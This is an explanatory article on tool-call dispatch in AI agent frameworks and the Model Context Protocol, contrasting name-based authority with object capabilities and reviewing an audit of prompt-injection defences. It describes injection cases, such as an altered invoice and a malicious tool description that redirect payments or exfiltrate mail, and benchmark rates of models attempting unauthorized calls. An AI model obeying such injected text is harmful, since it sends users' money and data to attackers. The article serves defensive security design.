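# How AI agent frameworks hand tools to models: names, identities and unforgeable references

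## What a tool call is and what a capability is

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on what the model writes. In response to a request, the model can write a tool call, which is a message that makes the software do something, such as change a file, send an email or transfer money. A tool call contains the name of a tool and its arguments, in a structured form that other software can execute. The host is the application that runs the model, receives its tool calls, and executes or forwards them.

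An agent system needs a way to determine what each tool call can access. In most frameworks, the model supplies a name and some arguments, and the authority to carry out the action comes from elsewhere, usually from a key, password or login session that belongs to the application or its user. Computer security has a different approach, dating from the 1960s, in which a program can act on a thing only through an unforgeable reference to it, and holding that reference gives the program permission. Such a reference is called a capability, which in this sense has nothing to do with how skilled a model is.

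The difference matters because agents read text that strangers wrote. A web page or an email can contain instructions that the model may follow, an attack known as prompt injection. The harm depends on what the agent's tool calls can reach.

### One tool call, step by step

The usual example in developer documentation is a weather lookup. A developer writes an ordinary function, `get_weather`, and a description that gives its name, a sentence on its purpose, and a schema for its arguments. The schema is written in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and specifies which fields a call must contain and their types. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides what happens next into five steps.

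1. The host sends the model the user's question along with the list of tool descriptions. OpenAI's service inserts the descriptions into the model's input, in a syntax that the model met in training.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which has a name, a set of JSON arguments and an identifier for the call.
3. The host reads the name, finds the matching function in its own code and runs it on the arguments.
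4. The host sends a second request that includes the result, typically as a string, tagged with the call's identifier.
5. The model writes its answer, or emits another tool call, and the loop goes round again.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop and states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives the schema and the result, but never the function's code. For a few tools, such as web search and code execution, Anthropic's servers rather than the developer's application execute the call, but the model's role is the same.

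Authority enters at the third step, which the documentation treats as a routine implementation detail. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* tells developers to run the tool "corresponding to that tool name". OpenAI's sample code calls the weather function for `get_weather`, calls the mail function with the address and body from the arguments for `send_email`, and raises an error for any other name. A real mail function has to log in to a mail server, and it will use whatever login the host has, since the tool call contains none. The mail is therefore sent under the host's login to an address the model chose.

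The message's identifier only lets the host match results to requests, so it offers no protection. OpenAI's strict mode makes the arguments fit the schema, which guarantees that the recipient field contains a string but not that the string is an address the user had in mind. OpenAI's advice not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows is more useful. If an earlier menu has settled which order the customer means, the refund function should take no order number, and the host's code should supply it. OpenAI presents this as a way to lighten the model's load rather than as a security measure, but it also means that the model's output no longer determines which order is refunded.

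### Hardy's compiler

Assembling an action from two sides in this way caused trouble almost fifty years ago at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy (1988) told the story about eleven years later in *The Confused Deputy*, and called it "nearly true", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so the operators gave it a "home files license", a permission to write files in its own directory. The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file with that name for writing. The operating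 system found that the compiler had a license for that directory and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes, and each had a problem. Restricting output to the user's own directory would stop users who had good reasons to send it elsewhere. Blocking file names in SYSX could shut out users with legitimate access, and SYSX didn't exist when the programmer wrote the code. Blocking the billing file by name would mean changing the compiler each time another sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the operators gave the compiler its license for a different job.

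Tymshare patched the problem with a new system call that let the compiler "switch hats", stating which of its two authorities a request relied on. Some applications later turned out to need more than two, and there were other kinds of authority besides access to files. The conditions under which a program could open a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s the last time Hardy wrote them down.

Designation means identifying a thing, whether or not one is allowed to use it. The user designated the billing file by typing its name, which anyone could do. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that its user exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone of sufficient standing. Unix file permissions work like that. A program asks to open a file by name and presents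 no credential, and the request succeeds or fails according to who is running the program. The compiler combined a name from one party with authority from another. Hardy calls a program in that position a confused deputy, meaning that someone who lacks the program's authority induces it to use that authority for them.

The host's code in the third step of a tool call is in about the same position as Hardy's compiler. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, makes this comparison at length. An agent connected to mail, files, a database and a command shell has ambient authority from all of them, so a line of injected text in an email can lead to a shell command. The post reports no experiment, and the analogy is loose at one point. Hardy's compiler did exactly what its code specified, while a model that obeys an injected instruction also makes an error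 about whose instructions to follow. It isn't obvious that a fix for the compiler's problem would help with that error.

### Capabilities

Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities. The operators give the compiler a capability to the statistics file when they install it. A user who wants debugging output passes in a capability to the file that should receive it. The compiler writes the statistics through the first capability and the debugging output through the second, and never handles a file name. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability to it, and so cannot pass one to the compiler. Hardy had a stake in this approach, since he worked for Key Logic, the company behind KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system. He reported that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, because one mechanism replaced several, but he gave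 no figures.

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both designates a resource and carries the authority to use it. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the term in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's survey of capability-based computers. They were designing, on paper, the supervisor program for a computer that many people's programs would share. In their design, each running computation has a list of capabilities, called the C-list. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and records whether the computation may read, write or execute it. The program refers to an object by its entry's position in the list and has no way to refer to an object that isn't listed.

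Mainstream operating systems instead attached to each file an access control list, which records the users who may use the file and how. Miller and colleagues call it a myth that capabilities and access lists are one table read by row or by column, as textbooks often present them. If the permissions sit with the file, programs need a separate way to say which file they mean, and the user slipped such a name into Hardy's compiler. Systems with access lists also tend, in practice, to give every program a person runs all of that person's permissions. A word processor can therefore do whatever its user can do, including, in Semgrep's examples, encrypting the disk and deleting the tax returns.

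Much of the modern theory comes from Mark Miller. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, started from the hazard that separately written programs, once someone combines them so that they can cooperate, may interfere with each other destructively. In the object-capability model that he and others developed, a capability is an ordinary reference from one software object to another, and to use it is to send the object a message. An object can come to hold a reference in only a few ways:

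- it had the reference when the system started;
- it created the other object, and so holds the first reference to it;
- its creator endowed it with the reference at birth;
- some object that could already reach both of them introduced them, by sending one a reference to the other.

A component cannot gain access just by knowing a name. New access can arise only from existing access, so a programmer can keep a component away from the network by checking that nothing with a path to the network also has a path to the component.

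A capability can point to any object, including a custom wrapper, so a holder can use ordinary code to derive a weaker capability from a stronger one. This is called attenuation. In Semgrep's example, a person who can read and write a whole file system writes a wrapper object that can only read within one subdirectory. The recipient gets the wrapper but no reference to the file system behind it. A wrapper can also impose an expiry date or a spending limit, and the recipient can wrap it again before passing it on.

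Revocation, making a capability stop working after someone has handed it out, looks harder, because once Bob holds a reference, nobody can take it from him. Miller and colleagues concede this but describe a workaround. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol. She creates a pair of forwarding objects, gives Bob a reference to the front one and keeps a reference to the back one. Bob's messages pass through both to Carol. To end his access, Alice makes the back one drop its reference to Carol. Bob still has his reference, but his messages no longer reach Carol. If he has passed the reference to Ted, Ted loses access at the same moment.

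The technique goes back to David Redell's 1974 dissertation, yet researchers kept writing for decades that capabilities can't be revoked. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro blame this error on analyses that treated who can reach what as the only means of control. Alice's forwarders control access by how they behave, though they can't take back a document that Bob has already read.

This literature is sometimes polemical, and it met resistance. USENIX Security rejected *Capability Myths Demolished*, as Miller (2003) told a mailing list in *Notice of New Thread*. Gutmann (2015), in a mailing-list thread also titled *Capability Myths Demolished*, objected that anyone can "demolish" myths with carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions that need not work in practice. In the same thread, Frantz (2015) replied to a reader who admired the paper but thought it cheated a bit by answering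 each complaint with an extension to the model. These objections have force as complaints about deployment, since mainstream operating systems chose a different design. They don't undermine the reasoning in Hardy's case, which needs no extension.

### Three kinds of unforgeable reference

"Unforgeable" can mean several things, depending on what does the enforcing.

In a memory-safe programming language, such as Miller's E, a program can't turn an arbitrary number into a pointer. It can only get references from the language's runtime by legitimate routes, and no text it could write is equivalent to one. Memory safety alone isn't enough, because a language that lets any code call a global function to open files by name still has ambient authority.

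An operating system kernel can keep the references in a table and give programs only positions in it. When a Unix program opens a file, the kernel adds an entry to a table for that process and returns a small integer, such as 3, called a file descriptor. The program passes this number in later reads and writes. Any program can write the number 3, but the kernel looks it up in the caller's own table, so a guess can only refer to something the caller already holds. Dennis and Van Horn's C-list works the same way. Miller and colleagues rate file descriptors as nearly, but not quite, object capabilities, because an access list governs the channel through which one process sends a descriptor to another. Also, a program typically gets its descriptor by opening a file by name, which relies on ambient authority.

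The last kind is a long random string. A server keeps a table that maps strings to resources, and it serves anyone who presents a string in the table. The "anyone with the link" address for a shared document is an example. The protection is statistical, since it relies on the string being hard to guess. A string with 128 random bits has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values, and an attacker who tried a billion of them each second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

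The risk is therefore that the string will be copied, rather than guessed. A string is data, so it can go wherever data can go, including a log, an email, a screenshot, or the text that a language model is working from. The software can't tell whether a transfer of characters also transfers a permission. W. E. Boebert used this problem in a well-known 1984 argument. A program with low clearance has permission to write to a low-level area of memory, and it stores a copy of that permission there. A program with high clearance, which may read that area, picks up the permission and uses it to copy secrets into the area. Boebert took this to be a flaw in capability systems generally. Miller and colleagues reply that it affects only those that can't distinguish capabilities from data, and most can. Systems that use plain strings as capabilities are vulnerable unless their designers add some protection,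 as some have.

### Questions to put to a system

Miller and colleagues compared systems on seven properties and gave test questions for six of them. Two of the questions are whether designating a resource always conveys the authority to use it, and whether a program must select which authority it is using. Other properties concern how finely a system can distinguish programs and resources, and whether one program needs access to another before it can delegate to it. The test adapted to agents starts with what the model emits. The table applies it to the file name in Hardy's story and to a Unix file descriptor, with the program in the model's place.

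| Question | File name given to Hardy's compiler | Unix file descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| What does the caller emit to designate the resource? | A name that means the same to everyone | A small integer that has meaning only for that process |
| Whose authority does the action use? | The compiler's, whoever supplied the name | The authority that the table entry carries |
| Can someone forge the designation? | Yes, by typing it | No; a made-up number finds nothing new |
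| Can a holder narrow it? | No | Mostly at opening, for instance to reading only |
| Can a holder pass it on? | The name travels, the permission doesn't | Yes, to a child process or over a socket |
| Can the giver revoke it? | Only by changing the permissions themselves | Through an intermediary, such as a pipe to a process that can stop forwarding |

In a tool call, the model designates both a tool and, in the arguments, a resource. A system can restrict one without restricting the other. For example, an agent that can call only `send_email` may still be able to write to any address.

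Some designs fall between the columns. Miller and colleagues compare them to keys, because a program must choose which credential to present, and a separate name identifies the resource. This removes ambient authority, but the program can still be confused. If it tries every key it has on whatever door somebody points out, it is in the same position as the compiler, so it has to remember what each key is for. In their 2003 paper, Miller and colleagues claim only that one common type of confusion, in which a malicious party designates a resource it has no right to, can't occur if designation and authority are inseparable. Semgrep's summary of a capability system goes further than this with the phrase "No confused deputies".

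### The altered invoice

Suppose a small firm uses a language model assistant that can read the firm's mail and has a tool for sending payments from its bank account. An employee tells the assistant to pay this month's invoice from a paper supplier. The firm has paid this supplier before and has its account number on file. But the invoice came by email, and a fraudster has added a line near the bottom saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account for payment.

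If the model goes by that line, it emits something like this:

`{"name": "send_payment", "arguments": {"account": "the fraudster's", "amount": 1840}}`

The host finds `send_payment` in its code, logs in to the bank as the firm, and pays. The fraudster gets the money without ever having access to the bank. The account number corresponds to the billing file's name, and the firm's bank login to the home files license. Nothing about the call is irregular, either, because the arguments fit the schema, the assistant is supposed to use the tool, and the employee did ask for a payment of that amount to that supplier.

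Suppliers do sometimes change banks, and an honest notice could use the same words as the fraudulent one. Refusing every unfamiliar account would stop the fraud, but it would also stop the firm from paying a supplier who has changed banks. So it matters where a system gets the account number and who can change it. If the host gives the assistant a reference that can pay only the account on file, up to some limit, the fraudster's line can't redirect the payment. With a reference that can pay anybody, the money still goes to the fraudster, however unforgeable the reference is.

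## Tools granted by name: function calling and application frameworks

A developer who wants an agent to make payments has to describe a payment tool to the model and arrange for code to run when the model calls it. The main model services and application frameworks link the description to the code by name. The developer grants a tool by putting its name on a list, and the host later looks up that name to find the code.

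### Registering a tool and looking it up

Developers who use a model service directly write the tool description themselves. Anthropic's *Define tools* specifies a name of up to 128 letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, a schema for the arguments, and a plain-language description, which it calls "by far the most important factor in tool performance". Anthropic's service then builds a system prompt, the instructions at the start of the model's input, from these definitions, so the model receives only text about each tool.

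Application frameworks are libraries that run the loop of requests and tool calls, and most of them can generate the description from the developer's code. In LangChain, the developer writes `@tool` above a Python function. The function's name becomes the tool's name, its documentation string becomes the description, and the declared types of its parameters become the schema. OpenAI's Agents SDK does the same with `@function_tool`, and Pydantic AI with `@agent.tool`. LlamaIndex's *Tools* warns that small changes to the wording of a tool's name or description can greatly change which tool the model chooses and what arguments it passes. Stripe publishes a toolkit that supplies one set of payment tools to several frameworks, including LangChain and Vercel's AI SDK, through function calling.

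Stripped of error handling, the lookup is a few lines in any of these:

```
tools = {
    "get_weather":  get_weather,
    "send_payment": send_payment,
}

call = next_tool_call(model)
function = tools.get(call.name)
if function is None:
    return "unknown tool"
check_types(call.arguments, function.schema)
return function(**call.arguments)
```

The last line passes the model's arguments to the function unchanged. Some tools need a second name for the lookup. For example, Anthropic's tools for operating a browser or a whole computer come in sets, with members such as `navigate` and `screenshot`, and Anthropic tells developers to dispatch on both the set's name and the tool's name.

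A tool name such as `send_payment` has a meaning only in the agent's own table, so a model that writes `delete_customer` gets an error unless the developer added an entry with that name. Unix file descriptors work in much the same way. For choosing a tool, dispatch by name already behaves rather like a capability system. Arguments have no such table. An account number means the same thing to everyone, and the function gets whichever one the model wrote.

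This comparison holds only if the host looks up names among the tools it meant this agent to have. LangChain describes registering every tool in advance, then filtering which ones the model sees by the user's permissions or the stage of the conversation. Injected text can still name a hidden tool and could lead the model to call it, so the host needs to apply the same filter when it looks up the requested tool.

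### The case for a short list

This design makes an agent easier to review, because the list of tools shows what the agent can do. The list is usually short. OpenAI suggests fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, because models choose more accurately from a small number. The developer wrote or chose the code behind each name and has reason to trust it. Text in an email can influence the arguments, but it can't change what the function does with them. The function can also check the arguments in any way a programming language allows, such as comparing the recipient with the firm's list of suppliers or looking up whether somebody has already paid the invoice. None of this requires a new operating system or a model that can handle an unfamiliar kind of reference. Web programmers have long handled data from browsers this way, since they also have to treat it as untrusted.

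Some of the checking can go into the schema. OpenAI recommends enumerated values, and its weather example uses them to restrict the temperature unit to Celsius or Fahrenheit. A payment tool could likewise list the account numbers of approved suppliers. With strict mode on, the model's arguments would then have to contain one of those numbers. The function should still repeat the check, because strict mode doesn't always apply. For example, OpenAI disables it when a fine-tuned model (one that a customer has trained further) makes several calls in one turn.

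But a tool list can be short because each tool does a lot. Anthropic advises developers to merge related operations into one tool. For example, a single tool with an `action` argument would replace `create_pr`, `review_pr` and `merge_pr`, which create, review and merge a proposed code change. This makes it easier for the model to choose a tool, but a reviewer has to read the code, or at least the schema, to find out whether the agent can merge changes. OpenAI's guide includes an extreme case, a sample tool named `code_exec` with the description "Executes arbitrary Python code." If that were an agent's only tool, a reviewer could learn almost nothing from the list about what the agent can do.

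The list at the start of a conversation can also leave out some tools. OpenAI's models from GPT-5.4 onwards support tool search, which lets the model find and load more tools as it works. A developer with hundreds of functions can keep the initial list within the recommended 20 and still give the agent access to all of them.

### Objects that the model never sees

A payment function needs an amount, an account number and a connection to a bank. The frameworks have several ways to pass resources like this connection to the tool's code without showing them to the model, though discussions of tool calling often omit this.

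In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the developer can create any Python object and pass it in at the start of a run. OpenAI's *Context management* explains that every tool function can then read the object's fields and call its methods, while the SDK keeps the object out of the model's input. Its example is a tool called `fetch_user_age`. When the user asks, "What is the age of the user?", the model calls the tool with no arguments, and the function takes the user's name from the hidden object. The model can't request anyone else's age because the tool has no argument for a name.

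LangChain has a similar mechanism, which it calls dependency injection, the usual software term for giving a component the objects it needs from outside. LangChain lists user IDs and database connections among the things to pass this way. According to LangChain's *ToolRuntime*, the developer adds a parameter named `runtime` to the tool function, and the framework fills it in during the call. The schema that the model sees omits this parameter. When LlamaIndex's Python code builds the schema, it leaves out the context object and any values that the developer has already fixed.

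These frameworks pass real references to the tool's code, but the model has only the function's name. Inside the host, a database connection is close to a capability in Miller's sense, and the model can't create one by writing a string. The resemblance is incomplete because an ordinary Python function also has ambient authority, beyond whatever the developer passed in. A developer who trusts the tool's code may accept that.

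The mechanisms differ in how many tools receive the hidden objects. In OpenAI's SDK, all the tools in a run share one context object. If it contains a bank connection so that one tool can pay invoices, a weather tool in the same run gets the connection too. OpenAI notes that an agent called as a tool by another agent doesn't get an isolated copy of this object by default either. LlamaIndex's TypeScript library lets the developer attach values to one tool at a time with its `bind` method. The tool's function then receives the model's arguments first and the bound values second. In any of the frameworks, the developer can also attach values to a single tool with a closure, which is a function that keeps access to the variables of the function that created it.

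The sample code for `bind` also shows how a tool can undo the separation. The function takes a user's access token as the bound value and a question from the model, then inserts both into a web address ending in `?token=…&query=…` without encoding the question. A question containing an ampersand can therefore add parameters to the request. Whether this does any harm depends on the server. Documentation samples often skip such details, but the mistake is easy to make in production, and neither the framework nor the schema would detect it.

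### Paying a supplier the host has already chosen

With a closure, the host can deal with most of the altered invoice described earlier, in which a fraudster added a line giving a new bank account. Suppose the employee opens the paper supplier's page in the firm's accounting program and presses a button that asks the assistant to pay the latest invoice. The host then knows which supplier the employee means before the model has read anything, and it can build a tool that pays only that supplier:

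```
def make_payment_tool(bank, supplier, limit):
    def pay_supplier(amount):
        if not 0 < amount <= limit:
            raise Error("amount outside the limit")
        bank.pay(supplier.account_on_file, amount)
        return "paid the account on file"
    return pay_supplier

tool = make_payment_tool(bank, paper_supplier, limit=2000)
```

The framework derives the schema from the inner function, so the model sees a tool with one field, `amount`. It reads the invoice, including the fraudster's line, and emits this:

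`{"name": "pay_supplier", "arguments": {"amount": 1840}}`

Even if the fraudster's line misleads the model, the money goes to the account on file, because the call has no field for an account and the inner function doesn't accept one if the model adds it. The host doesn't have to detect the injection or check whether the new account is genuine.

The fraudster can still affect the amount and the number of payments. An invoice with a false total of 1,990 would pass the check. The limit applies to each call separately, so a model tricked into making ten calls of 1,840 would pay the supplier 18,400. A few more lines in the outer function could keep a running total or make the tool work only once.

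The binding can also cause confusion if the supplier really has changed banks. The tool pays the old account, but the model, which was never given that account number, may report to the employee that the money went to the new one. As OpenAI points out, a model has access only to the data in the conversation, so the tool should return something like the last four digits of the account it paid.

Stripe offers a version of this for platforms that handle payments for many shops. A developer can set a shop's account, such as `acct_123`, as the default for requests in the configuration of Stripe's toolkit. Stripe also runs a server that provides tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for tools on separate servers. According to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, platforms should name the account in a `Stripe-Account` header, which is set in the host's configuration,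 not by the model. If one shop's assistant then reads a message that mentions another shop's account, its tools don't switch to that account.

### When the model has to choose

All this works only if the host can identify the resource in advance. If the employee had typed "pay everything due this week", the model would have to work out which suppliers to pay and write its choice as text.

The host could create a separate payment tool for every supplier with a bill due, but thirty suppliers would already exceed OpenAI's suggested number of tools. It could instead offer one tool with a list of permitted suppliers, or number the suppliers and keep a table of what each number refers to. All these arrangements limit payments to suppliers the host has approved, but a misleading invoice could still cause the model to pay one supplier for another's goods. If the employee asks the assistant to pay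 a new supplier, the host has no account on file to bind.

To get better results from models, Anthropic recommends that tools return "semantic, stable identifiers" rather than opaque internal references. Its examples are slugs (short readable labels such as `northern-paper`) and UUIDs (long standard identifiers). A readable label probably helps the model choose the right supplier, but a fraudster can also type it into an invoice. The host therefore has to look it up among the suppliers this agent may pay, rather than in the firm's whole database.

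### An audit of the defaults

If the model has to choose, something needs to check its choice. In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher, published *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, an audit of whether popular frameworks do this by default. (In the title, "capability" means a tool's presence on the agent's list, not an unforgeable reference.) The audit covered the public source code of LangChain (with its companion library LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. The test was whether any fixed rule examines the actual argument values after the model emits a call and before the tool takes effect, and blocks the call if it fails the check or the check itself breaks down.

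The answer was no for all of them. The audit applies to particular snapshots of the code, which Mellafe Zuvic identifies by their commit numbers so that others can repeat the work:

| Software | Version audited | What limits the agent by default | What happens to the model's argument values |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | `00ad96c` and `bdb323e` | The list of tools, and in common cases a check of the arguments' form | The framework passes them to the tool |
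| LlamaIndex | 0.14.23 (`520aa4e`) | The list of tools | The framework passes them to the tool |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | `0b4961f` and `f54c9e6` | A list of allowed actions, and the permissions of the Stripe key | The toolkit forwards them to Stripe |

The frameworks' code resembles the pseudocode above. LangChain's older dispatcher finds the tool in a table called `name_to_tool_map` and runs it, and LangGraph's newer one uses a table called `tools_by_name`. Developers can attach callbacks, functions that the framework runs on each tool call, but a callback can't reliably block the call through its return value. LlamaIndex has its own `tools_by_name`. If the model calls a tool that isn't in the table, LlamaIndex reports this to the model and continues, without treating the attempt as a security event. Stripe's toolkit passes some values through unchecked, including the amount, the currency,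 the customer and the address to which Stripe redirects the buyer.

Mellafe Zuvic then ran a test with real LangChain tools connected to an imitation payment system. The test replaced a live model's output with a fixed tool call to change a merchant's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain's normal dispatch executed the call, and a companion test found the same gap in LlamaIndex. ScopeGate, the paper's proposed checking program, blocked the identical call.

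Mellafe Zuvic reports no vulnerability in the frameworks and treats the results as design choices that leave authorization to the developer. A defender of the frameworks could add that LangChain cannot determine which payout accounts belong to a particular merchant. The only general check it could ship would block every call until the developer writes rules, and many developers would presumably turn that off.

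The audit's question also doesn't account for some safe designs. It covers only checks between the model and the tool, so a framework gets no credit for making it easy to put checks inside the tool or to bind an argument in advance. For example, if the host of the test setup's refund tool had fixed in advance which payment to refund, as OpenAI suggests for order numbers, the model would have had no payment reference to get wrong. This doesn't work for the tool that changes the payout account, because that tool has to accept a new account. Either the new account has to come from somewhere the attacker can't write, such as a form that the merchant fills in, or some code has to check it.

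### How often models attempt the wrong call

A missing check would matter less if models rarely made bad calls. The same paper summarizes a companion benchmark in which Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models on text with injected instructions. A model failed a trial if it attempted an unauthorized call or revealed a marker planted for the test. The injections were "task-aligned", meaning they presented the forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task.

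Twelve low-cost models, the kind a company might choose for a busy service, made the attempt at a mean rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for fifteen flagship models. The paper gives no confidence interval for either mean. Rates varied widely between individual models. Among the low-cost models, gpt-4o-mini (from 2024) and glm-4.5-air had rates of 1.000, and gemini-3.1-flash-lite had a rate of 0.980. Among the flagships, glm-5.2 had a rate of 0.087 and gemini-3.1-pro-preview had a rate of 0.000, though some others had high rates.

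A separate set of runs compared the task-aligned injections with cruder ones that asked for the same action:

| Model | Attempt rate, crude injection | Attempt rate, task-aligned injection |
|---|---|---|
| glm-4.7 | 0.283 | 1.000 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 0.000 | 0.571 |
| mistral-large | 0.027 | 0.459 |
| Latam-GPT, in English | 0.320 | 0.520 |
| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 0.240 | 0.040 |

For the first three models, the increase is large and statistically clear, with 46 to 74 trials each. A developer who tried only the crude version would have thought Gemma was perfectly safe. The results for Latam-GPT, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 adapted for Latin America, are harder to interpret because the English increase could be chance and the Spanish rate fell. Mellafe Zuvic ran a compressed copy of this model and had it write its tool calls as plain text, so formatting problems may explain some of the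 difference.

Another test, closely resembling the altered invoice, used a replica of a payment assistant on WhatsApp. The injected text imitated business email compromise, a fraud in which the sender poses as a trusted contact and asks for a routine change to payment details. glm-4.5-air and gpt-4o-mini each attempted the unauthorized payout in all 10 trials.

None of these figures is a rate of successful attacks, since the tools were sandboxed and no money moved. One person wrote the test cases for the paired comparison, delivered the injections in one way, and used only single-turn tasks. That person also has a product to recommend, although it is open source. A deployed agent may have stricter instructions than these models had, or filters on what it reads. But real attackers can try many wordings, and the jump between the two columns shows how much wording can matter. The figures are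 enough to rule out one argument for the default design, that a well-formed call from a reputable model is probably what the user wanted.

### What has changed since the audit

LangChain still runs tool calls without such a check unless the developer adds one. It documents two relevant add-ons. The first pauses the agent so that a person can approve, edit or reject a call, an option the audit had already noted. The second, Auto mode, is in beta and requires LangChain 1.5.0 or later. Before each call, a second model estimates the probability that the call is risky or that the user didn't authorize it, and Auto mode blocks the call if the estimate is 0.5 or more. Tools that the developer hasn't listed run without this check. Even for listed tools, Auto mode wouldn't satisfy the audit's test, which requires a fixed rule rather than a model's estimate. The LlamaIndex finding applies to version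 0.14.23, and later releases may differ.

Stripe now checks individual transactions by default, but on its own servers and not in the toolkit that the audit examined. When an agent uses Stripe's MCP server with a user's login, Stripe can require the user to confirm certain actions, including refunds and transfers of money. The agent gives the user a link, the user reviews the details in Stripe's dashboard, and after approval the agent tries again. The requirement has to depend on the action and not just on the tool's name, because a single tool, `stripe_api_write`, handles refunds along with many other changes that need no confirmation.

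Agents that work without a user's login use a special type of key. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* lists default rules for these keys that require approval for refunds, cancelled subscriptions and outbound payments. From December 2026, the MCP server will reject full-access keys and any restricted key that lacks the agent tag, so developers won't be able to avoid the rules there by using an older key. The audit didn't examine this server, so some of these protections may be older than the audit. The approval rules also rely on a person to notice when the account on the screen is the wrong one.

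## The Model Context Protocol: named tools and handles the model carries

The tools in the last section came from the developer who built the agent, or from a library they picked. With Stripe's Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, Stripe runs the code behind the tools and writes the descriptions that the model reads, and it can change either without asking the developer. MCP lets one host use many such servers, run by different companies, without custom code for each. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software libraries when it released a new version on 28 July 2026.

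The new version also changed how a server keeps track of work that takes several calls. The server now gives the model a string, which the model passes back to continue the work. Such a string could serve as a capability, but the specification leaves most of the work needed for that to the server's developer.

### Listing tools and calling one

Before the model does anything, the host sends each server a `tools/list` request. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification, the server answers with a name, a description and an argument schema for each tool. The host puts the definitions from all its servers into the model's input. When the model emits a tool call, the host works out which server offers that tool and sends it a request like this:

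`{"method": "tools/call", "params": {"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "New York"}}}`

The server runs its own code and returns a result, which the host passes to the model. If the name isn't on the server's list, the server returns an error.

The request names a tool and a location, and the server supplies the authority to carry it out. The server may have its own password for a database, or it may act under a login the user granted. A server can also run on the user's own machine. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* tells hosts to warn users that such a server runs with the same privileges as the host, and recommends a sandbox. Without one, a local file server can open any file the host can.

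This arrangement has an advantage over the frameworks that Mellafe Zuvic audited, because a payment company's own server can check which payout accounts belong to a merchant. The specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs and implement access controls. The password also stays on the server, so neither the model nor the host can leak it.

(MCP's documents call the host's end of a connection the client. They also use "capabilities" for the optional features that a client or server supports, which has nothing to do with the security term.)

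### Several servers in one context

Tool names only have to be distinct within one server, and even that is a recommendation. If a mail server and an accounting server both offer a tool called `search`, the host needs a way to tell them apart. The specification recommends adding a prefix, which gives the host a table something like this:

```
routes = {
    "mail_search":       (mail_server, "search"),
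    "accounting_search": (accounting_server, "search"),
}
```

A host that merged the lists without prefixes might keep only the entry it loaded last. A search of the firm's accounts, including whatever the model had entered, would then go to the company that runs the mail server. The prefix also has to come from the host's own settings, because two servers can report the same name for themselves. The specification therefore advises hosts not to rely on the reported name.

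Over the web, each request includes the tool's name twice, once in the body and once in a header called `Mcp-Name`. A gateway, which is software that filters traffic between host and server, can then block a call without reading the body. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, explains in its guide to the new version that the server must reject any request in which the two names differ. Otherwise, a gateway might approve `search` while the server ran something else.

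Prefixes determine which server gets a call, but a server can still rewrite its tools' descriptions at any time. A host can subscribe to notices that a list has changed, and each list comes with a number of milliseconds for which the host may treat it as fresh (300,000, or five minutes, in the specification's weather example). Both features help the host pick up new text quickly. But *Tools* does not require the host to compare a new description with the one the user approved, or to ask the user again, so a tool that looked harmless when the user approved it can later have quite different instructions under the same name.

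A host can partly address this by storing a hash, a short fingerprint, of each definition and stopping if it changes. This check doesn't detect a server that changes its code but keeps the same description. A reviewer can't see a remote server's code, unlike a function in the developer's own program, and so has to trust the server's operator.

Text from one server can also affect calls to another. Suppose the small firm's assistant uses its bank's server, which offers `send_payment`, and a free server that looks up exchange rates. The exchange-rate server's operator writes in the description of `get_rate` that payments to foreign suppliers now go through a clearing account, and gives the account number. The model reads this description whether or not it calls `get_rate`. If it treats the description as true, its next `send_payment` call will contain the clearing account's number, and the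 host will forward the call to the bank under the firm's login, even though the exchange-rate server never contacts the bank and has no permissions there.

Data can also leak the other way. The schema for `get_rate` might include an optional `context` field, with an instruction in its description to paste in the invoice the model is working on. A model that followed the instruction would send the firm's mail to the exchange-rate company as an ordinary argument. Tool results can carry the same kinds of instruction, since they also enter the model's input. In an object-capability system, a programmer would look for any path connecting the two servers. In MCP, that path is the model's input, which every server the host connects can write to.

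The specification's defences are mostly recommendations to the host. A person should always be able to refuse a tool call, and the host should show the user the arguments before sending them and validate results before passing them to the model. The specification doesn't explain how to validate results written in natural language. Hosts must treat a tool's annotations, optional fields that describe how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless the server is trusted, but no matching rule covers the tool's description, which the model is much more likely to act on. Servers must sanitize their outputs, but this doesn't help if the server is malicious. Keeping the payment tool out of any conversation that includes a server the host doesn't trust is a more dependable protection.

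### The revision of 28 July 2026

Until July, a host and server began by exchanging their protocol versions and features in a step called `initialize`. The server could then issue a session ID, which the host sent in a header with every later request. The server used the ID to find the data it had stored for that host, such as the contents of a shopping basket. An operator with several machines had to route each host back to the one that had issued its session. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the new version removes both the `initialize` exchange and the session. Each request now includes its own version and features, so any copy of a server can answer it.

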